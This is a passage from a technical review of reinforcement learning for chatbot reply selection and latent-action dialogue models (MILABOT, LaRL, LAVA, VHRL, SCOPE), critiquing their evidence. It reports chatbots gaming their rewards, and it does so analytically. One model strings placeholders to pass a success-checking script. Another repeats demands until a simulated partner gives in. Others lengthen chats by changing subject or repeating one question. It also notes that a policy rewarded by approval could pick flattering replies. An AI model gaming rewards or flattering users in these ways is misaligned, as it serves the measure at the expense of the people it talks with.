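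| Policy | 29 July–6 August 2017 | 6–15 August | 15–21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning in simulation | 3.15 ± 0.20 (30) | 2.92 ± 0.12 (32) | 3.06 ± 0.17 (34) |
| REINFORCE, users' scores | 2.86 ± 0.21 (38) | 3.06 ± 0.12 (34) | 3.03 ± 0.18 (31) |
| REINFORCE, predicted scores | 2.84 ± 0.23 (35) | – | – |
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 ± 0.22 (32) | – | – |
| Crowd ratings | 2.80 ± 0.21 (35) | – | – |
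| Predicted user scores | 2.74 ± 0.21 (28) | – | – |

In the first test, Q-learning did significantly better than every other policy in one-sided tests for improvement. A two-sided 95% confidence interval for its lead over the hand-written rule runs from about −0.01 to 0.59, and one marginal result among five such comparisons is weak evidence. REINFORCE scored higher than Q-learning in the second test, though not significantly, and the two were level in the third. Across all three tests, weighted by number of users, both average about 3.0.

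Chance is enough to explain the reversals, though a change in audience could also explain them. Serban and colleagues suggest that more children may have been using the chatbot during the school holidays, and that they may have enjoyed the riskier replies that Q-learning chose.

They also conclude that both reinforcement learning policies did substantially better than all the others. The first test does not support this for REINFORCE, which tied with the hand-written rule at 2.86. The later tests cannot show whether reinforcement learning helped, because they left out the rule and the policy trained on crowd ratings.

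The scores were too noisy to detect small improvements. Their standard deviation was about 1.5 points, so detecting a true difference of 0.1 four times out of five would take about 3,500 ratings per policy. The first test had about 200. Scores also reflected the whole conversation, including misheard words, the user's mood and any disappointment that the chatbot would not play music. The predictions of the model trained to estimate scores had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with the real ones. The averages exclude users who gave no score, and the researchers think many of them were dissatisfied.

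Ranking the policies by conversation length gives a different order, since the policy with the best score in the first test had the second-shortest conversations. The teams that reached the competition's final averaged a score of 3.31, higher than MILABOT's best policy, with only 26 utterances per conversation. Even so, the researchers take MILABOT's long conversations as a sign that it was probably the most engaging entry, although they note that some may have come from frustrated users repeating themselves.

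The policies learned to choose different kinds of reply. REINFORCE strongly favoured the template replies, which were safe and often generic. Q-learning chose more facts, search results and comments from news readers, and its replies contained about a third more noun phrases (1.98 against 1.45). Training could not make either policy's sentences less grammatical, but it could lead a policy to favour dull ones. Crowdworkers had also overrated generic replies, so the researchers manually lowered the top rating from 5 to 4 for four response models.

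A selection policy also depends on the quality of its candidate replies. When the policy trained on crowdworkers' ratings was evaluated on their test data, about 46% of the replies it picked were poor or very poor. A better policy would have avoided some of these, but where every candidate was bad, only better response models could have helped.

### Picking a type of reply

Xu and colleagues had their chatbot choose a dialogue act, a label for what an utterance does in the conversation, before writing the reply. Six of the seven acts combine a statement, question or answer with either keeping to the current subject or switching to a new one, and the seventh covers greetings, thanks and requests. If someone says they plan to visit Tokyo this summer, "Where are you going to stay in Tokyo?" is a question that keeps the subject, and "When will your summer vacation start?" is one that switches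 it.

Three people labelled the dialogue acts in 500 conversations from Baidu Tieba. A classifier trained on these labels then labelled the 9 million conversations in the training data. One network learned to predict the next act from the conversation, and another learned to write a reply, with the act added to its input as a special word.

For reinforcement learning, the researchers froze the network that wrote the replies and trained only the one that chose the act. The chatbot talked to a copy of itself, and the reward for an act $a$ in state $s$ was

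$$r(a, s) = 0.67\,\mathbb{E}[\text{length}] + 0.33\,\mathbb{E}[\text{relevance}]$$

They estimated both terms by simulating ten continuations of the conversation. Length was the total number of turns, up to 20. Another network scored how relevant each reply was to what came before. If this score runs from 0 to 1, one extra turn adds 0.67 to the reward, while going from completely irrelevant to perfectly relevant replies adds only 0.33.

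The table compares this chatbot before and after reinforcement learning. Judges rated single replies from 0 to 2, as in the earlier comparison with hand-written rewards.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replies rated 0 (irrelevant, senseless or ungrammatical) | 27.9% | 34.1% |
| Replies rated 1 (usable) | 47.5% | 38.6% |
| Replies rated 2 (relevant, informative and interesting) | 24.4% | 27.3% |
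| Average turns with a copy of itself | 7.36 | 7.87 |
| Average turns with people | 5.24 | 5.58 |
| Conversations with itself that switch the subject | 65.4% | 94.4% |
| Conversations with people that switch the subject | 38.1% | 48.1% |

Training produced more very good replies and more bad ones, and the average rating fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.93. The reward probably explains this. Simulated conversations ended when a speaker's consecutive turns, or three turns in a row, were too similar. The policy could therefore lengthen conversations by changing the subject more often, even if its replies became less relevant. Xu and colleagues also attribute the extra bad replies to the more frequent subject changes.

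They see switching the subject as a skill that keeps people talking, because 85% of human conversations longer than ten turns contained a switch, compared with 47% of those shorter than five. But longer conversations have more opportunities for a switch. About 19% of the human utterances switched the subject, and if switches occurred at random at that rate, 57% of four-turn conversations and 90% of eleven-turn ones would contain at least one.

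The simulated conversations do not clearly show that switching helps either. After training, conversations with a switch averaged 8.18 turns, down from 8.66, and those without one averaged 2.67, down from 4.78. The overall average rose only because far more conversations contained a switch. The conversations with human testers, who decided when to stop, are better evidence. The gain there was about a third of a turn, and the researchers report a significance test only against the rebuilt 2016 chatbot.

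*Deep Reinforcement Learning For Modeling Chit-Chat Dialog With Discrete Attributes* (Sankar and Ravi, 2019) used more types and a different reward. Its chatbot predicted two labels for its next reply, each from a set of about ten, and then wrote the reply to fit them. The two labels can be combined in about 100 ways, compared with a vocabulary of 25,000 words. One set of labels came from Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations, and the other from Frames, which contains conversations about booking holidays.

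The reward was the ease-of-answering term from 2016, which is high when a dull phrase is unlikely to come next. The printed formula lacks the minus sign, so it would reward making dull phrases more likely, but the text describes the reward correctly and the results suggest that the code used the correct version. The researchers also penalised changes to the policy network's weights. That network includes the encoders, so if the decoder shares them, as the design suggests, reinforcement learning could still affect the wording indirectly.

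Three judges compared 200 replies from the chatbot before and after reinforcement learning. They found the later replies more diverse in 55% of comparisons and less diverse in 29%, and more relevant in 43% and less relevant in 27%. On film subtitles, the frequencies of eight stock phrases added up to 56% of replies before reinforcement learning and 15% after.

The changes varied by phrase. "I don't understand why" fell from 15.6% to zero, but "I have no idea" rose from 3.3% to 4.3%, and "thank you so much" stayed at about 7.5%. The policy can avoid a type of reply, but it cannot select a better reply of the same type. One of the Frames labels is "thank you", so the chatbot may produce "thank you so much" whenever the policy picks that label.

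These results cover single replies, so they don't show whether the chosen types led to better conversations. Much of the gain may also have been possible without looking ahead, since the reward depends only on the next message.

### What the categories leave out

Of the utterances that people labelled for Xu and colleagues, 56% were statements that stayed on topic. A comforting remark, a joke and an insult can all be statements of this kind, so a policy that chooses only the dialogue act cannot favour one over another.

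Categories from other kinds of conversation fit casual chat even less well. The Frames labels include "offer" and "no result", which make sense for a travel agent searching a database, and the Switchboard labels include "non-verbal" and an abandoned turn. Sankar and Ravi kept only the ten most common labels in each set because the rest had too few examples. This rule removes rare labels that might matter to the person, such as thanking, which has only 67 examples in Switchboard compared with 72,824 for statements without an opinion.

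The labels are also unreliable. The classifier used by Xu and colleagues was right 70% of the time, while always guessing the most common act would be right about 56% of the time. People agreed only moderately when they labelled the same utterances. A reply-writing network that learns from wrong labels may stay on the subject after the policy has chosen to switch, and the reward is then credited to a switch that never happened.

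*Ensemble-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chatbots* (2019) clusters candidate replies from raw text and uses the clusters as actions, so the reply types don't have to be defined by hand. However, replies with similar wording can still affect people differently. Saleh and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to adjust a learned code for the whole utterance.

### Planning in a deployed assistant

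Cohen and Boutilier (2023), in *Using reinforcement learning for dynamic planning in open-ended conversations*, describe dynamic planning as the ability to look ahead and change the plan as a conversation develops. In 2022, their team at Google reported a system that planned this way in Google Assistant. Language models trained by supervised learning condensed the conversation so far into a vector. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on crowdsourced data used this vector to choose among actions that changed from turn to turn, as MILABOT's candidates did.

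In a live experiment, the system did substantially better than a strong supervised model on several measures. This is better evidence for reinforcement learning than the Alexa Prize tests because the experiment compared the system directly with the supervised model and found a clear improvement. But the developers ran the test themselves, on a complete system, and better results on measures of use would not prove that people had better conversations.

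The same division of work suits large language models. A small policy can choose a strategy, such as asking about the person's last remark or offering an opinion, and pass it to the language model as an instruction. The policy can also have the model generate several replies and then choose one. Classifiers chose among BlenderBot's 20 candidates this way, but they scored each reply by the reaction it was likely to get next. A planner would also estimate how the conversation might continue after that.

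A language model can follow far more varied instructions than a network trained on seven labels, so the categories become less restrictive. But the policy still depends on what the model writes. If all 20 candidates for a metaphor about time describe a river, the policy can't choose a different metaphor. And if the model tends to flatter people, a policy rewarded for their approval can choose the most flattering candidate every time.

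## Learned latent codes as actions

The dialogue acts in Xu and colleagues' chatbot came from a list that people had written, and a joke and an insult could fall under the same act. A chatbot can also learn its own set of actions from ordinary conversations. In a latent-variable dialogue model, one network turns the context $c$ into a probability distribution over codes and draws a code $z$ from it. Another network, the decoder, writes the reply $x$ from that code. The codes are called latent because the training data contain contexts and replies but no codes. The probability of a reply adds up all the ways of reaching it:

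$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_z p(z \mid c)\, p(x \mid z)$$

Suppose a person writes "My exams are over" and the network gives code A a probability of 0.7 and code B 0.3. From code A, the decoder writes "Congratulations!" 40% of the time and "What will you do now?" 5% of the time. From code B, the figures are 2% and 50%. The question has a probability of 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.185. If questions earn more reward, reinforcement learning can raise the probability of code B to 0.8. The question's probability then rises to 0.41, while the decoder's probabilities for each code stay the same.

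Training makes the human replies more probable, and codes help when they separate one kind of reply from another, so nobody has to label code B as "ask a question". Developers choose only the number and form of the codes. The resulting groups of replies may not match any difference that matters to a listener, because the network only learns to make words easier to predict.

### The policy gradient on codes

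Zhao, Xie and Eskenazi (2019), in *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents*, call their method LaRL, for latent action reinforcement learning. Each turn of a conversation contributes three factors to its probability: the probability of the code, the probability of the words given the code, and the probability of the other speaker's answer. REINFORCE needs the gradient of the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. The other speaker's answer does not depend on the chatbot's parameters, so its gradient is zero. If the decoder's parameters stay fixed, the term for the words drops out too, which leaves

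$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} R_t\, \nabla \log p(z_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

where $R_t$ is the discounted reward from turn $t$ onward, minus a baseline. The word-level gradient has another sum inside this one, over the $U$ words of each reply. The horizon therefore falls from $TU$ steps to $T$, as it does when a policy picks whole replies.

Zhao and colleagues tried two kinds of code. A Gaussian code is a list of 200 numbers, each drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the network computes from the context. If a drawn number leads to a better result than the baseline, REINFORCE moves the mean toward it. A categorical code consists of $M$ separate variables with $K$ possible values each, and its probability is the product of the variables' probabilities:

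$$p(z \mid c) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} p(z_m \mid c)$$

With $M = 10$ and $K = 20$, there are $20^{10}$ possible codes, or about 10 trillion. The network needs only 200 outputs to define a distribution over all of them.

Ten latent variables with 20 options each give about 10 trillion possible codes, far more than the number of words in any vocabulary, although Zhao and colleagues describe the latent action space as much smaller than the vocabulary. Each single choice is smaller, with 20 options instead of thousands. The ten variables also share one return, so five replies still involve 50 random choices. But the ten choices for a reply all happen at once, so a reward that comes two replies later is only two steps away.

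The decoder can either add up the vectors for the ten values or use attention to weight them anew at each word. Zhao and colleagues designed the attention method for long replies that do several things, such as giving a train's arrival time and offering to book it.

### Learning the codes before any reward

Before reinforcement learning, the model has to learn codes from human conversations. Adding up 10 trillion terms for every reply is impossible, so the standard method trains a helper network $q(z \mid x, c)$ that also sees the human reply and guesses which code would produce it. Training then maximises

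$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[q(z \mid x, c) \,\|\, p(z \mid c)\right]$$

This quantity, the evidence lower bound, is never larger than $\log p(x \mid c)$, so increasing it raises a lower limit on the likelihood. But during training the decoder receives codes only from the helper network, which has the response as an input. In a real conversation, the codes must come from the context alone. Zhao and colleagues attribute very poor language to this mismatch. On negotiation dialogues, a Gaussian model trained this way had a perplexity of about 110,000.

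Their simplified objective removes the helper and draws codes from the context during training too:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lite}} = \mathbb{E}_{p(z \mid c)}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(z \mid c) \,\|\, p(z)\right]$$

Here $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution, uniform for categorical codes and standard normal for Gaussian ones, and $\beta$ is 0.01. With this penalty, the same Gaussian model had a perplexity of 5.35. For categorical codes, the penalty amounts to a small entropy bonus. A network that always picks the same code incurs a penalty of 0.01 × 10 × log 20, or about 0.3 nats per reply. After reinforcement learning, the categorical model's best negotiation score was 7.27 points with the penalty and 4.23 without it. Zhao and colleagues explain that the unpenalised model had too little randomness to explore.

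The randomness disappears because the simplified objective can score a single compromise code above a random choice between specialised codes, even when the random choice predicts replies better. Suppose half of all people answer "My exams are over" with congratulations and half with a question. One code gives congratulations a probability of 0.4 and the question 0.05, a second code does the reverse, and a third gives each reply 0.2. Choosing equally between the two specialised codes makes each reply 22.5% likely, compared with 20% under the third code. With a perfect helper, the full objective can reach log 0.225 ≈ −1.49 for the specialised codes, which is higher than log 0.2 ≈ −1.61 for the compromise. The simplified objective averages the logarithms instead, so the specialised codes score (log 0.4 + log 0.05)/2 ≈ −1.96, which is lower than the compromise.

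So the simplified objective pushes the network toward one code per context, and the decoder again chooses between congratulating and asking through its choice of words. Reinforcement learning can still change the chatbot's behavior by assigning one context a code that the decoder learned in another.

### Negotiation and travel bookings

Zhao and colleagues tested LaRL on Lewis and colleagues' negotiation data and on MultiWoz, a collection of 10,438 conversations in which people look for things such as hotels, restaurants and trains. Neither task is open-domain dialogue, since a program can check whether a negotiator won points or a traveller got the information they asked for.

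The table compares the best model with latent codes, which used ten categorical variables, with the best word-level model, which kept the supervised updates of the original study. Both played against a fixed partner. The last column counts the different replies each model used across all test scenarios.

| Negotiation | Perplexity | Points | Deals reached | Different replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
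| Words, before reinforcement learning | 5.23 | 3.75 | 59% | 109 |
| Words, after | 8.23 | 7.61 | 86% | 5 |
| Latent codes, before | 5.35 | 2.65 | 41% | 58 |
| Latent codes, after | 6.14 | 7.27 | 87% | 202 |

The word-level model won slightly more points using only five sentences. It kept demanding the hat and the ball until the simulated partner gave in. The latent model's replies became more varied, and Zhao and colleagues credit it with new strategies such as asking what the partner wants. In one of their published examples, though, it is persistent in the same way, but in better English. It asks for the hat and the balls, is refused, asks again in other words and gets them. Neither model was tested against people, and in the original study people had often walked away from negotiators that worked well on the simulated partner.

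To compare the two kinds of training fairly, Zhao and colleagues introduced the language-constrained reward curve. At each checkpoint $i$ they record the perplexity $p_i$ on human replies and the average reward $R_i$. For any perplexity limit $x$, the curve gives the best reward among the checkpoints that stay under it:

$$y(x) = \max_{i:\, p_i < x} R_i$$

With a perplexity limit of 7, the latent model in the table keeps its full score of 7.27, while the word-level model is scored on an earlier checkpoint with a lower reward. Unlike a single score, the curve shows how much perplexity worsens as reward rises. One weakness is that perplexity measures how well a model predicts human replies, so a model can keep a good perplexity and still write the same dull sentence every time. Another is that picking the best checkpoint in the test environment favours models whose scores were high by chance.

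Training on MultiWoz had no simulated user. The reward was the usual success score for recorded conversations, which measures whether the generated replies contain everything the recorded user asked for.

| MultiWoz | Perplexity | BLEU | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, before reinforcement learning | 3.98 | 18.9 | 61.0% |
| Words, after | 17.11 | 1.4 | 79.1% |
| Latent codes, before | 4.05 | 19.1 | 57.4% |
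| Latent codes, after | 5.22 | 12.8 | 79.2% |

The paper's main claim is a gain of 18.2 percentage points over the previous best result, from 61.0% to 79.2%, but the 61.0% belongs to a model without reinforcement learning. Word-level reinforcement learning gained 18.1 points, so the codes added almost nothing to the success rate, though they kept the replies readable. The word-level model had learned to string together placeholders for train numbers and days, which was enough to pass the script that checked for them. Adding one supervised update per hundred repaired its language but limited its success.

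Even the latent model lost a third of its BLEU score, although its decoder was frozen. The decoder still produced the same words from the same code, but reinforcement learning can choose codes that were rare or absent in the decoder's training. Nearly all codes were rare or absent, because there are 10 trillion of them and fewer than 10,000 training conversations. Zhao and colleagues suspect that Gaussian codes did worse for the same reason. Gaussian codes are unbounded, and training on them with REINFORCE was unstable and often diverged. In negotiation, the best Gaussian model scored 6.67 points, compared with 7.27 for the categorical one.

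MultiWoz is a poor test of planning because its user turns are recorded. A reply cannot change what the user says next, so planning ahead only helps the system supply all the requested information by the end. The placeholders also make codes easy to reuse, because the decoder can offer a train without specifying which one. In open conversation, the code would also have to carry the subject, and ten variables with 20 values each hold at most 43 bits.

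### Whether the codes stand for actions

In *LAVA*, Lubis, Geishauser and colleagues (2020) suspected that LaRL's codes mostly summarise the context. Under the simplified objective, the code is drawn from the context and the network that produces it never receives the reply as input, which fits the calculation about exam replies. They add a second task that requires knowledge of the reply, in which an autoencoder compresses a human reply into a code and reconstructs the reply from it.

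They used the autoencoder in three ways:

- As pre-training, its decoder becomes the chatbot's decoder, and a new network learns to pick codes from the context.
- As a target, its code for the human reply replaces the fixed distribution $p(z)$ in the penalty, so the network that reads the context learns to pick similar codes.
- In joint training, the chatbot alternates between predicting replies and reconstructing them, at a ratio of ten to one.

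With categorical codes, the version that uses the autoencoder as a target reached 83.4% success on MultiWoz after reinforcement learning, compared with 78.2% for Lubis and colleagues' rerun of LaRL. Joint training reached 81.0%, and the two forms of pre-training reached 77.1% and 79.9%. With Gaussian codes, joint training beat LaRL (70.4% against 66.5%), but the other three versions did worse than LaRL.

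To check what the codes mean, they measured how tightly the codes cluster by the kind of action in the reply, such as offering a booking. Their index divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them, so higher is better. Before reinforcement learning, LaRL's categorical codes scored 23.3 and those of the best new version scored 25.3, which gives little support to the suspicion. After reinforcement learning, LaRL fell to 17.5 and the new version rose to 41.8. The index does not predict success very well either, since the jointly trained categorical model scored lowest (6.6 before and 16.9 after) but still succeeded more often than LaRL.

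They also took the codes for a single hand-picked pair of replies about bookings, one for a hotel and one for a taxi, and decoded the points between them. The new version's replies mostly stayed on the subject of booking, while LaRL's passed through addresses and phone numbers.

Under a revised scoring script, the best version scored 94.8%, while the human-written replies scored 82.3%. That gap is a reason to doubt the score, and the same system did far worse with paid workers in the 2022 study by Lubis and colleagues. Better codes let reinforcement learning raise the reward further, including the part of the reward that was wrong.

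The autoencoder also helps with offline learning. Recorded conversations contain words but no codes, so offline training has to start by finding the code for each reply. In the 2022 study, the autoencoder's encoder does this, which lets training keep the policy's codes close to those of the recorded replies.

### VHRL and open conversation

Saleh and colleagues applied latent actions to open-domain dialogue and called their method variational hierarchical reinforcement learning, or VHRL. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, a manager makes the infrequent, high-level decisions and a worker carries them out. Here the manager is the network that follows the conversation and draws a Gaussian code of 600 numbers for each reply. The worker is the decoder that picks the words. Both learn from the reward through a joint loss:

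$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[\alpha_m R^m \log p(z_t \mid s_t) + \alpha_w R^w \log \pi(x_t \mid z_t, s_t)\right]$$

$R^m$ and $R^w$ are the future rewards of the manager and worker, and the weights $\alpha_m$ and $\alpha_w$ set how strongly each level learns. The two levels can have different rewards, for example one based on repetition for the manager and one based on swear words for the worker, but Saleh and colleagues used the same reward for both. With $\alpha_m = 0$ the loss is ordinary word-level REINFORCE, and with $\alpha_w = 0$ it resembles LaRL.

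The resemblance is incomplete because VHRL's decoder receives a summary of the conversation as well as the code. Even with $\alpha_w = 0$, training would change the network that produces this summary, which could change the wording. LaRL avoids this because its decoder receives only the code.

The chatbot trained by talking to a fixed copy of itself. Each conversation began with a random line from the training data, and each side then had three turns. Saleh and colleagues kept conversations short because longer ones tended to degenerate and go off-topic.

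VHRL used the same five hand-designed rewards as Saleh and colleagues' word-level chatbot. The weights were 0.5 for avoiding repetition, 0.25 for questions, 0.15 for sentiment, and 0.05 each for similarity to the other speaker's message and for avoiding toxicity. Saleh and colleagues rescaled every reward to the same mean and spread before weighting it, so these weights reflect each reward's influence, unlike weights on raw word counts.

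Training improved the measured rewards. VHRL beat word-level REINFORCE at reducing repetition and raising similarity, which depend on the whole sentence. It matched REINFORCE on sentiment and toxicity, which depend more on single words. Training against toxicity cut the share of replies with a swear word from 1.5% to less than 0.5%.

The table gives crowdworkers' ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for the chatbots trained on all five rewards together and for two trained without reinforcement learning.

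| Chatbot | Fluency | Diversity | Total of four ratings | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline Ψ-learning | 3.89 | 3.13 | 11.17 | 11.44 |
| VHRL, levels trained separately | 4.15 | 3.61 | 12.24 | 12.14 |
| Transformer, no reinforcement learning | 4.17 | 3.23 | 12.36 | 11.28 |
| Word-level REINFORCE | 4.47 | 3.67 | 13.84 | 11.60 |
| Starting model, no reinforcement learning | 4.53 | 4.43 | 14.27 | 10.94 |
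| VHRL | 4.65 | 4.26 | 14.49 | 12.84 |

VHRL is the only trained chatbot that people rated above the model it started from, but by just 0.22 points on a scale from 4 to 28. The paper gives no confidence intervals for these ratings. Total ratings in the studies by Jaques and colleagues, collected on the same website, had confidence intervals of one to two points, so neither this lead nor VHRL's 0.65-point lead over REINFORCE is likely to be distinguishable from chance. VHRL seems to have changed the chatbot's behaviour without visibly lowering its ratings.

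Saleh and colleagues take the longer chats as a sign of interest, but their second evaluation, in which each chatbot trained on a single reward, is evidence against this. In that evaluation, people had the longest chats (12.98) with the chatbot they rated lowest.

| Single reward | REINFORCE, total rating | VHRL, total rating |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 9.80 | 14.14 |
| Little repetition | 11.92 | 13.12 |
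| Low toxicity | 11.98 | 12.82 |
| Sentiment | 12.43 | 12.28 |
| Similarity | 12.10 | 11.14 |

Averaged over the five rewards, VHRL leads by about one point, mostly because of the question reward. REINFORCE quickly learned to ask a single question over and over, which earned more reward than VHRL's varied questions but much lower ratings. Without the question reward, the average lead is 0.23.

The similarity reward gave the opposite result. VHRL raised measured similarity more than REINFORCE did, but people rated its replies as less connected to what they had typed (2.22 against 2.73). As with LAVA, the method that optimized a poor reward more effectively gave worse replies.

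Published samples show a similar problem. The chatbot trained on sentiment answers "hello!" with a polite, cheerful but unrelated remark about spending a lot of time in its sunroom. The one trained against toxicity answers "you're an idiot" with nearly the same remark.

The baselines are modest. The Transformer had eight encoder and eight decoder layers and was trained on the same 109,000 Reddit conversations as the other models, while DialoGPT, from the same year, was trained on far more. Beating this Transformer is therefore weak evidence about how the method would compare with large pretrained ones. For word-level REINFORCE, Saleh and colleagues describe neither a KL penalty nor continued supervised training, the usual protections against drift. The offline chatbot could not try out its own responses during training, and its low rating fits the earlier finding that offline training made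 chatbots worse than their starting models.

### Where the benefit comes from

Latent actions shorten the horizon, shrink the action space and, in LaRL, keep reinforcement learning from changing the decoder. None of these studies isolates one of these effects, but they differ enough from one another to allow some conclusions. A newer method is a useful comparison because it does not shorten the horizon.

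Li, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Multimodal Conversational Agents with Coverage-Enhanced Latent Actions*, draw a code for every token of the reply. Their method extends CoLA, which Chengxing Jia and colleagues introduced in 2025 for language models that handle only text. It works in three steps:

- A network that sees the next token picks one of 128 codes for it, and a second network has to predict that token from the preceding text and the code.
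- A policy network learns to guess the code without seeing the next token.
- Reinforcement learning changes only the policy network, while the network that writes the tokens stays frozen.

The policy chooses among 128 codes instead of 152,000 tokens. Many tokens share a code, and the frozen network picks the token that suits the text. Batch-constrained Q-learning is similar in that a pretrained model also limits which words a reward can promote.

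Li and colleagues tested the method on role-playing and personalised conversations about images, with replies of about 200 tokens. A language model scored each reply, and the score was divided by that of a reference answer. Averaged over four reinforcement learning algorithms and four test sets, this ratio was 0.835 with token-level training and 0.891 with codes for a model with 3 billion parameters. The gain was smaller for a model with 7 billion parameters, from 0.859 to 0.882. On one test set with unfamiliar users, the codes did not improve the smaller model's ratio.

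| | LaRL | VHRL | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code drawn | Once per reply | Once per reply | Once per token |
| Form of the code | 10 variables with 20 values | 600 continuous numbers | One of 128 values |
| Decoder during reinforcement learning | Frozen | Trained | Frozen |
| Advantage over word-level training | Equal reward, much better language | 0.65 rating points, possibly chance | Scores about 4 points higher |

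A shorter horizon does not seem necessary. Li and colleagues found a gain without one, and word-level training on MultiWoz reached the same success rate as LaRL despite its longer horizon. VHRL gives some evidence that a shorter horizon helps, since it outperformed REINFORCE on rewards that depend on whole sentences. But VHRL also kept the word-level signal, so it never relied on the short horizon alone.

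The evidence for freezing the decoder is stronger, but it concerns language, not reward. Perplexity on MultiWoz rose to 17.11 when the reward could change the decoder and to 5.22 when it could not. VHRL trained its decoder, yet fluency stayed at the level of the starting model. Word-level REINFORCE hardly damaged fluency there either, so Saleh and colleagues' setting may have put less pressure on the language than a reward computed by counting placeholders. Their version with separately trained levels did badly, but it was not a test of freezing, because it still trained the decoder and only blocked the decoder's gradients from reaching the manager. Saleh and colleagues had expected this version to fail because a good policy over so many continuous numbers is hard to learn without a signal from the words. LaRL's trouble with Gaussian codes supports their reasoning.

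A smaller set of actions probably helps exploration. Li and colleagues sampled several replies to each message during training, and with all four algorithms the replies varied more in meaning when the actions were codes rather than tokens. Some of the gain may instead come from the long extra training stage used to build the codes, which drew on captioned images, news articles, Wikipedia pages and a large text collection. The paper describes no such stage for the token-level models.

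A simple experiment would separate these explanations. Researchers would train a latent-variable chatbot and a chatbot whose code changes at every word, each once with the decoder frozen and once with it free, and then have people talk to all four versions.

### Planning in a space of meanings

Large language models already write good replies, so a developer may prefer to leave the model's parameters unchanged and plan which reply to send. Searching ahead with the language model is slow because each simulated conversation requires new text for both speakers. *Broaden Your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs Using Semantic Space* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that simulates future turns without generating any text.

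An existing model $f$ turns the conversation so far, $s$, into a semantic vector. The language model proposes several replies, and each reply $a$ is represented by the change it causes, $f(s + a) - f(s)$. A small network learns from recorded conversations where a conversation is likely to move next in this space, including the person's answer, and another network estimates the reward at each point. Monte Carlo tree search then simulates many possible continuations, running more simulations for promising replies, and picks the reply with the best average outcome. The semantic vector serves as the latent code, though $f$ is never trained on reward.

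Chen and colleagues tested two rewards, the length of the person's messages and the absence of harmful content. They ran five-turn conversations from 100 openings, with a language model playing the person. With one second of planning per turn, their method earned more reward than a search that wrote out its simulated conversations and had 70 seconds. It also did better than choosing the reply with the highest immediate reward. Simulating further ahead helped up to about four turns, which is some evidence that a reply's later effects matter, at least for a simulated person.

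Because the program only picks among replies the language model proposed, training cannot cause language drift. Choosing a reward is as difficult as it was in 2019. Chen and colleagues use the length of people's messages as a proxy for engagement, and also give a commercial reason, which is that many providers charge by the token. In the BlenderBot experiment, choosing replies likely to get long answers also produced somewhat more unfriendly replies. A search that looks five turns ahead could find such replies more reliably than a classifier that looks one turn ahead.

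The vectors may also limit what the search can plan for. They come from Llama Guard 2, which Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. That training encourages different vectors for a threat and a greeting, but does little to separate a funny reply from a flat one. If two replies have nearly the same vector, the search predicts nearly the same future for both, even if a person would react to them very differently.
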